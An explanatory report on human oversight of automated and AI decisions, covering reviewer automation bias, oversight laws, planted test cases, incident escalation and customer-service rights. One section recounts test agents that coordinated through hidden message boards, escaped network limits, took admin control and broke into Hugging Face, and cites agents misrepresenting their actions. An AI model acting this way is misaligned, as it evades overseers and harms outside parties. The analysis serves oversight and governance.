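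*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

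| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages count only the cases with wrong suggestions, so they look worse than the 7 per cent. The order of events may also matter, since the tissue experts recorded their own estimates before they saw the software's. The experiment shows that expertise is only a partial defence, but it doesn't show how often radiologists go wrong with a real product, because the suggestions were simulated and almost a third of those in the later cases were wrong.

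The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as an answer becomes harder to check. It also describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide accurately, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without any.

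People can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial, published in 2024, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

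According to *Humanwashing* (2026), Vaccaro and colleagues found across more than a hundred studies that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI outperformed people, but when it did not, the combination did better than either alone.

If an airline's software handles ordinary cancellations more accurately than its staff, having an employee approve each one could introduce more mistakes than it removes. But when a booking has a label that the rules don't cover, an employee who understands the purpose of the rules can probably judge it better than the software. Reviewers are most useful in cases like this, so the escalation trigger should select them for review.

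### Laws that rely on a person

Many governments have made human review a general condition for using software in decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official texts. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

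Green objects that, according to most research, people cannot do what these policies expect of them. An organization can easily satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve everything. Giving reviewers discretion does not guarantee better decisions, and none of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight. Several recommend explaining the software's reasoning to the reviewer, but in experiments explanations have sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

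His examples include errors in both directions. Police in London judged a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often rejected a risk-scoring tool's recommendation to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. They also made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. A judge may have good reasons to depart from a score, so a high number of detentions alone doesn't prove the judges wrong. The racial difference is stronger evidence that their overrides introduced bias.

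Green also acknowledges a case in which review worked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect use a tool that predicts whether a child will later be removed from home. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors. People can sometimes improve on a system, but both Allegheny's staff and London's police would satisfy a law that merely requires human review.

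Green's second objection is that these rules can make a bad system look acceptable. Officials who would hesitate to let flawed software decide alone may approve it if a person makes the final decision. If the system then causes harm, they can blame that person, who becomes the moral crumple zone. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators' "sloppy" work, although he had himself estimated the system's error rate at 96 per cent. Even perfect reviewers would not solve every problem. In the Robodebt scheme, an official who checked every calculation correctly would still have sent out unlawful debts.

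Green would move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before an agency adopted an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and supply evidence that staff could oversee the software. Researchers would test people and software together in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve them. None of the 41 policies required such a test.

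The proposal would be slow and expensive for minor decisions, and people in a laboratory may behave differently from tired officials with a queue of cases. Green wrote before companies began using AI agents widely, and he left open how much oversight could improve with better training and design. But it is hard to dispute his main demand, that an agency relying on human review to make a system safe should be able to show that the reviewers catch errors.

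### How supervision wears down skill

A reviewer who passes such a test before launch may get worse at reviewing over time. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face. Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the agreement between the two works is not independent confirmation.

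The researchers begin with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more work a system takes over, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared for the rare failure in which she has to step in. Agents also cause what Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call approval fatigue. An agent asks for permission so often, and usually for something harmless, that the person stops reading the requests. Someone who no longer does the underlying task also loses skill at it, and a new employee may never acquire that skill.

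The builder can make errors harder to catch by training the agent on people's approvals. A tired reviewer approves a weak but confident-sounding plan that an alert one would reject, and the builder records the approval as a success. The agent could then learn to write plans that are easy to skim and hard to question. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and do not claim to have observed it.

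Experienced developers supervising coding agents have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the direct answers later turned out wrong, they had trouble spotting even obvious errors. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an early study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity, but that is weak evidence about whether an airline employee will notice a bad refusal. The general case for skill loss is plausible and draws on decades of automation research, but how much skill people lose by supervising agents is still uncertain.

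Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that people using a search engine judge its results, whereas people using an agent must authorise actions while a plan is unfolding. Adaptation also requires feedback. Someone who picks a bad search result usually finds out soon, but the employee who approves a wrongful refusal may never learn of the mistake, particularly if the passenger gives up.

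The danger is probably greatest for an employee who approves every decision. A reviewer on an escalation path at least gets regular practice in difficult judgements. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee agents rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks.

### Why override rates mislead

A deployer might check whether reviewers are doing their job by looking at the override rate, the share of the software's decisions that reviewers reject. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that the decision is really automated. But a deployer cannot tell from the rate whether the overrides were right.

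Suppose the airline's software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Two reviewers each see all 1,000 and override 20.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors corrected | 18 | 1 |
| Correct decisions changed to wrong ones | 2 | 19 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 34 | 68 |

Reviewer B does no better than chance, since 20 cases picked at random would contain one error on average. After her review, more decisions are wrong than the 50 the software got wrong by itself. A manager who looked only at the override rate would rate her equal to Reviewer A, and requiring a minimum number of overrides could make both reviewers worse.

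Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If overrides fall from 20 to five, the software may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the case is complicated. They also propose tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes are higher. But a fast reviewer may be skilled, so none of these signs is conclusive.

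A second person who rechecked the 20 overrides would soon find that 19 of Reviewer B's were wrong, but not how many errors either reviewer had let through. To measure that, the airline can plant cases whose correct answers it knows. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, a different task or more training.

Reviewer A catches 18 of 50 real errors, or 36 per cent, so she should catch about 14 of 40 planted ones. Reviewer B should catch about one. We can also use the planted errors to estimate how many real errors nobody found. If Reviewer A catches 14 of 40, her detection rate is 35 per cent. She corrected 18 real errors, so the total is probably about 18 ÷ 0.35, or 51, very close to the true figure of 50. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones.

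Five planted cases would be too few, because Reviewer A would miss all of them about one time in nine and would then look no better than Reviewer B. The airline should also include correct decisions with known answers, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Old refusals that the airline later reversed would make realistic test cases, as long as the reviewer's answer cannot alter a real passenger's booking.

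Reviewers may reasonably dislike being monitored with planted cases. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. They also point to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted cases and check the rest less carefully.

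### Designing the job

The experiments suggest that a reviewer needs enough time to look at the original booking and the rules, since a summary may leave out the fact that matters. Time pressure made the tissue experts' errors worse, and Spatola argues that productivity targets make it rational for officials to accept the software's answer. Shorter sessions and regular breaks would also help with fatigue, though an airline would have to employ more reviewers.

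Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, according to the research Green reviews. Training on the particular ways a system fails, such as an unknown label or an outdated rule, is more likely to help than telling people to be careful. Reviewers could also record their own decision before they see the software's, which improved results in experiments Green cites. However, the tissue experts made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours a more thorough separation, in which the person and the software judge independently and a procedure then combines their answers. The airline could do this for part of its sample, which would also keep reviewers in practice, and send disagreements to a second reviewer.

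The reviewer must be able to reverse the decision, and reversing it should be no harder than approving it. Allegheny County requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override. This may discourage careless overrides, but the experiment with 2,784 people suggests it will also discourage some correct ones. If the airline wants reasons, it could ask the reviewer for one sentence in every case, both when upholding a refusal and when reversing it.

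A reviewer also needs protection from penalties for disagreeing. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers should not benefit from the outputs they approve, and that employers drop targets that reward volume. A reviewer whose bonus depends on money saved has a reason to uphold refusals, and one who must close 60 cases a day has a reason not to check the rules. Reviewers also should not be penalized for honest mistakes on planted test cases, or they will concentrate on spotting the tests. An employer may still have to reassign a reviewer who keeps missing errors.

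A reviewer with fewer approvals to make would be more likely to give each one proper attention. Software can check things that need no judgement, such as whether a payment reached the right account. For the rest, Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. When the agent cancelled a whole booking to compensate a passenger for one flight, the reviewer would have seen the voucher and the lost flight home on the same screen. But the unit has to be small, or the reviewer will have to read another 7,000-word log.

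An airline or agency can test these arrangements before launch by giving its reviewers planted cases, with the usual time limits and screen. The audit would then cover the reviewers as well as the software. If reviewers catch 36 per cent of the errors, the organisation should assume, when deciding whether to release the system, that the other 64 per cent will get through. That might be tolerable for small refunds that the airline can pay later. A benefits agency that got the same result for false accusations of fraud would have to repair the software or keep it out of use.

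## Records, warnings and the authority to stop a system

A reviewer who handles refund disputes for several weeks may notice a pattern that no single case reveals. Suppose nine of the refusals she reversed this month concerned flights labelled "rescheduled". She can pay those nine passengers, but the software will reject the next such claim, much as Robodebt kept producing debts after tribunal members had cancelled some. Her warning will help later passengers only if it reaches someone who can correct the rule or switch the software off.

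Passi and Singh want organisations to arrange this before they adopt an agent, because "auditability should not depend on vendor goodwill after something goes wrong". The table applies their list to the airline. The last row comes from Singh's *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026).

| To settle before adoption | What the researchers ask for | A possible answer at the airline |
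|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Security breaches, but also unauthorised tool use and results reached by an unsound method | Several reversed refusals with the same cause, even if every passenger was eventually paid |
| Which records to keep, and for how long | Logs that bear on an incident, with a clear duty to retain them | The booking, the version of the rules, the agent's actions and the reviewer's decision, for as long as a passenger can claim |
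| Who may inspect them | The deployer and independent assessors, as a contractual right | Airline staff and an outside auditor, without the vendor's permission |
| Who can halt the agent or revoke its credentials | Specified people with time, training and authority | A duty manager, at any hour |
| Who may allow a restart | A safety team that can refuse | Someone whose budget does not suffer from the delay |

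Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent use other systems. The power to revoke them matters in addition to the power to halt an agent, because stopping one copy of the refund agent achieves little if another copy can still use the same key to the payment system.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could attack software, and ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products, in an environment that should have had no open internet connection. The agents weren't making decisions about customers or claimants, but the incident is an unusually well-documented case of warnings that failed to stop a system.

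Many news reports described the agents as "going rogue". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports an objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, that the phrase confuses autonomy with faulty incentives in a task people had assigned. Singh adds that the phrase obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the break-in possible. He sees a failure of escalation, in which evidence of trouble did not lead the people in charge to intervene.

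The dates in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), largely support him.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response remained unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
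| 5 July | After the service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The message board was still unknown to the leaders of the response | OpenAI resumed the tests |

By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up another message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July, after a new alert.

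Singh attributes the delay to each team seeing a different problem. A researcher reading a transcript might see odd behaviour in one task, while security staff might see suspicious network traffic and operators might see a fault. Axios likewise concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

Poor communication explains the events of early July better than it explains the decision on 27 June. The responders that day had connected the network activity, the message board and the test. They knew that agents were communicating through an unauthorised channel and still saw no need to stop. Telling more people might have led to a different decision, but a rule that made such behaviour a reason to halt would have been more dependable.

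OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January, lets employees report concerns about the safety of its technology, allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation. Such a policy protects an employee who decides to complain. But the team that noticed the message board in May also needed to know that security leaders should hear about it, even if nobody wanted to make a complaint.

### Who may allow a restart

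The July repair closed the weaknesses responders had found, but the agents exploited a different one within about a day of the restart. OpenAI had repaired the service without addressing the agents' tendency to look for ways around their limits. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier message board and unintended internet access were available. A halt on 27 June might therefore only have postponed the trouble, unless OpenAI had also examined the agents' behaviour before restarting.

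Singh wants a safety team to weigh the findings of research and security staff before work resumes. The team could demand changes beyond the repaired service and withhold approval if it lacked evidence that the agents would stay within their authorised limits. The company would have to record its evidence and reasons for any restart so others could examine the decision later.

He draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Vaughan described a "normalization of deviance", in which engineers and managers repeatedly judged a technical problem manageable, and each decision to proceed made the next one easier. The comparison fits OpenAI only in part, because the leaders who oversaw the July repair did not know about the message board and so could hardly have grown used to it. Recorded reasons would still have helped, because the July team could have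 read what the June team had found.

OpenAI was more cautious in another case, which it disclosed in July 2026. It had taken an internal model offline after the model circumvented restrictions. Before redeploying the model, OpenAI replayed situations in which it had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This is closer to the evidence Singh wants, although OpenAI assessed the results itself. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the decision to take the model offline but warned against patching one incident after another while the underlying tendency remains.

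### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. OpenAI gave them roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they interviewed nine researchers. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn. They also could not collect data directly from OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI supplied more data when they asked.

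They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not examine

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern,
- how the behaviour arose in training,
- how far the security breach extended,
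- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or
- whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agreed period began on 26 June, although almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The alert of 27 June was therefore within the period, but none of the seven questions covered what OpenAI's staff had done about it.

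OpenAI's own account is therefore the main evidence about the decisions to continue and restart. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The company says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. For this reason, Singh wants the remit of outside investigators to include company decisions. Even with a complete explanation of the agents' behaviour, an outsider would not know why people who had been warned let the test continue.

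Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that they depended on companies' invitations, though less heavily than hired auditors depend on their clients. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from admitting investigators in future. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal or contractual right of access would reduce that pressure.

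METR has asked companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and to investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR mainly wants to know what drove the agents and how training produced those motives. Singh's proposal would have investigators examine the managers' reasons too. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. That would help evaluators read the records, but they would still need permission to judge a decision to restart a system.

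### Defining an incident and keeping the evidence

A warning can fail to reach the right people because of how staff classify it. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company had followed its security procedures with Hugging Face but treated the wiki posts more like a research finding.

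OpenAI argued that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed a European Union code of practice with reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is unclear whether the wiki posts would count as such a breach. A deployer can reduce this uncertainty by listing the events that staff must report, whichever team sees them first and even if no one has yet suffered a loss.

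METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and one for what it did to avoid detection. These scales suit agents that break rules, but they would miss many of the failures that matter to benefit claimants. Robodebt's software would have scored zero on both because it openly applied the rule officials gave it. A benefits agency would therefore also need to count a cluster of reversed decisions as an incident.

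Passi and Singh do not say how long an organisation should keep its logs. The Hugging Face dates show how a short retention period could destroy evidence. When OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, 69 days had passed since the first known message-board post and 91 since agents first wrote a file to the shared service. Under a 30-day limit, the logs of both events would already have been deleted. Under a 90-day limit, the log of the earlier event would have been deleted the day before. The researchers who studied the wiki could reconstruct deleted pages only because the site had kept its edit history.

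Records of a decision about a person should last at least as long as someone can reopen that decision. An agency that can demand five-year-old payslips, as the agency running Robodebt did, should keep its own evidence for at least five years.

The records must also be out of the agent's reach. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7 per cent of their transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately misrepresented, always in small and obvious experiments. They found no successful large-scale tampering but could not rule it out. Passi and Singh warn organisations against asking the agent to explain itself afterwards instead of keeping a proper record. Such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

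### Privacy, volume and needless stops

Detailed logs can create risks. A refund record may contain a passenger's payment details or the illness that kept her from travelling, and the vendor may regard the agent's instructions as a trade secret. Keeping logs for longer also increases the amount of data that could be stolen. These risks justify restricting access, but they are weaker reasons to deny it to an investigator. OpenAI let the METR team read unredacted transcripts on its premises, then controlled what they could publish and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. An airline could similarly let an auditor inspect complete cases on site but publish only the pattern of errors.

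The volume of records is a harder problem. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Even if each held only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 240 words a minute would need 52 hours for one transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take about 68,000 hours, or 34 years of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do much of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could, but admit that they probably missed other errors and cannot rule out deliberate deception.

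However, deciding to stop a system requires much less reading than fully reconstructing what happened. On 27 June, responders did not have to understand thousands of messages to know that agents were using an unauthorised channel. An airline could suspend a faulty rule after a handful of similar refusals and work out later how many passengers it had affected. Singh notes that more reviewers will not help unless someone combines their findings into a judgement about the whole operation.

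A readily available stop button can also cause harm. Suppose an alert suggests that the refund software is misreading its rules. Halting the software for an hour would cost the airline $1,000 in delays and overtime. If the fault is real and goes uncorrected until morning, the software would wrongly refuse 100 passengers $200 each, a loss of $20,000. The halt is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault exceeds 1,000 ÷ 20,000, or 5 per cent, so the airline should stop the software even if nine alerts in ten prove false. But if false alerts arrive every day, staff will soon be tempted to ignore them, so the airline must also improve the alerts.

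Shutting down a whole system may be wrong where people depend on payments, as they did in Michigan during the pandemic. A benefits agency could suspend refusals and debt notices while still paying approved claims. OpenAI is developing tools that halt tests by type of work, agent or task, which should make it easier to stop one activity without stopping the others.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It reported that this caused significant expense and delayed its research. Expense and delays give managers a reason to resist a halt, so it is risky to leave the decision to the people whose project will fall behind.

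### What OpenAI says it has changed

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning when they use tools in training or tests. The monitors alert researchers and security staff. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also plans to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

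Under the new 30-minute rule, doubt among staff is enough to justify a pause. In June, the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. The rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the June alert as severe, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

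Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the incident with the new monitoring. The system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test on an incident it had studied closely, so the result is limited evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar failure or how often they would interrupt harmless work. A real case in September offers some further support. Within 15 minutes, the monitors flagged a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

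Employees can also ask OpenAI to disclose misbehaviour publicly. The company will publish cases that are ready within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Larger investigations can take longer, so the firm deadlines do not cover the most complex cases. Hugging Face would have been one of these larger investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Employees cannot force publication, because senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a report needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

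By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. An internal group of safety leaders may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

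OpenAI has promised to clarify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Its August plan does not name the team that will approve restarts, or promise the written reasons that Singh wants. Without those reasons, a team responding to the next failure could again approve a restart without knowing what its colleagues had already seen.

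## Customer service: the right to reach a person who can help

A customer who finds a fault in a company's software can often report it only to that same software, whereas the OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' message board could alert a colleague. Consumer advocates base their case for a right to reach a person on this problem. A support bot that can refuse a refund, lock an account or withhold a payment makes decisions about the customer's money, unlike one that only gives opening hours. If she can't get past the bot, she has no remedy short of a lawsuit.

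Samuel Levine, who heads New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told reporters that some companies have "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" and to obstruct refunds (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Robert M. Kaplan of Stanford University grants in Lookout Santa Cruz that AI answers routine questions well, but argues that companies too often use it as a barrier, which saves them money by making customers spend time getting around it.

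Elliott Advocacy's *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* describes a PayPal customer, Pollick, who typed "Yes" four times without being connected to the person the system had promised. She wrote to the company's executive office and heard nothing. After a consumer advocate contacted PayPal, the company called her, apologised and returned her money. A single story from an advocate can't show how common such cases are, but it does show that PayPal had somebody who could return the money and that Pollick couldn't reach that person on her own.

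### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After a grandmother's death in Ontario in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved travellers. As the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts, the website's chatbot said that travellers could claim the reduction after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week.

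The case is famous for its ruling on responsibility. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The ruling is narrow. It binds only the two parties, and it concerns wrong information from a chatbot in a case where Air Canada's staff refused the refund.

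Moffatt had no trouble reaching people. On the day of the death, an Air Canada representative gave the approximate reduced fare by telephone. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails that winter, and in February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The warning had reached someone who could pass it on, unlike in many of the failures described earlier. The airline still did not pay, but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

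Fifteen months after the first application, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. The damages should have been $670.88, because the decision contains two $10 errors in adding up fares and taxes, both in the airline's favour. A human reviewer with full authority can also make mistakes, and a simple spreadsheet would have caught these.

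### What the consumer bureau found at American banks

A bank customer can lose a legal protection, as well as time, when a conversation with a chatbot fails. *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reported that the ten largest commercial banks all used chatbots and that about 37 per cent of the US population had dealt with one in 2022. Banks have legal duties to handle disputes, and the Bureau warned that a chatbot might recognise a dispute only if the customer used particular words. If the chatbot misses the dispute, the bank never starts the process for resolving it. The chatbot may also answer by repeating the record that the customer says is wrong.

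The Bureau drew on complaints from the public. One customer was told twice that the bank would open a dispute and issue a credit within 48 hours, but the dispute never appeared. Another received a debt notice from a company where they had no account, and its chat kept telling them to log in. A third was stuck repeating the same steps on the day a card payment was due and expected a late fee, though nobody had decided to penalise them.

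The Bureau also suggested that companies might prefer automated systems partly because such systems are less likely to waive fees or negotiate. The complaints don't show how often any of this happens, because satisfied customers rarely write to a regulator. Most of the industry was still using simple rule-based chatbots, so the findings are a poor guide to how well current agents understand a dispute.

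The study imposed no new duties. In 2024 the Bureau planned a rule requiring banks to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, according to The Lever's *You Love to See It*. No such federal requirement followed. The study was still on the Bureau's website in January 2026, and the older laws on disputes still apply, but the Bureau has lost much of its power. The Governor of California (2025) called the Bureau "weakened" when he signed a law strengthening the state's own financial regulator.

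### California's 15-minute rule

California has now written access to a person into law for most large companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide that sell goods or services to Californians. Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) sets out the main duties. A company must

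- disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled,
- give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every service channel during business hours,
- make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day, and
- make a good-faith effort to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and all waits together under an hour.

A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000. Only public prosecutors can enforce the Act, although Hunton's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* warns companies that customers may still try to sue under the state's unfair-competition law. A company that misses the 15-minute deadline may still be within the law, because it meets the good-faith standard if it follows commercially reasonable practices designed to comply.

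The penalties are a serious deterrent only if prosecutors count each stranded customer as a separate violation. The CFPB cited an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per conversation. At that rate, an airline with 10,000 conversations a day saves $7,000 a day, so a single $10,000 penalty would cancel less than a day and a half of savings.

The Act exempts some of the cases where reaching a person matters most. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) notes that hospitals are exempt when they communicate about payment as well as treatment. A patient disputing a hospital bill therefore gains nothing from the Act. Credit reporting agencies are also exempt, even though one complaint in the CFPB's study came from someone whose refinancing had stalled for two weeks because no one would answer questions about a frozen credit report.

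It is unclear whether California could enforce the rule against the airline in the refund example. The airline would be large enough to fall under the Act, and neither legislative committee's analysis mentions an exemption for airlines. But federal law restricts how far states can regulate airlines' services, so a court might block enforcement.

### Who wanted the law and who opposed it

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) lists ten supporters of the bill. Nine are labour organisations, led by the bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, District 9. The tenth is TechEquity Action. The 22 opponents include associations of banks, insurers, technology companies and travel firms. The Assembly had passed the bill by 56 votes to 16.

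The unions were open about their interest in protecting jobs. The sponsor told legislators that AI tools could displace workers, and the committee quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said in 2025 that customer support jobs would be "totally, totally gone". The unions' account of trapped customers may still be true, as may the account of quick service given by companies that want lower costs. The Act protects jobs only indirectly, though. Its "customer service agent" may be a contractor, and the committee's analysis mentions no requirement that the agent work in California or the United States.

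Opponents had already won several concessions. The Chamber of Commerce read the March version as capping a single hold at five minutes and total hold time at ten. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the April version extended those limits to 15 minutes and an hour and required only a good-faith effort. By late June, companies could offer an appointment instead, and those without a telephone service at the start of 2026 did not have to create one.

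These changes answer some of the remaining objections. InternetWorks, an industry group, complained that the bill would force companies to provide human support for free apps and to offer it by phone. But the June bill did not cover services with a free option, and it exempted companies without a phone line. InternetWorks also argued that phone calls create security risks, because companies record them and the recordings may contain sensitive details. That is a fair point, but chatbots can leak information too. The Assembly committee cited researchers who had tricked the computer maker Lenovo's chatbot in a way that could have let attackers read customers' live chats.

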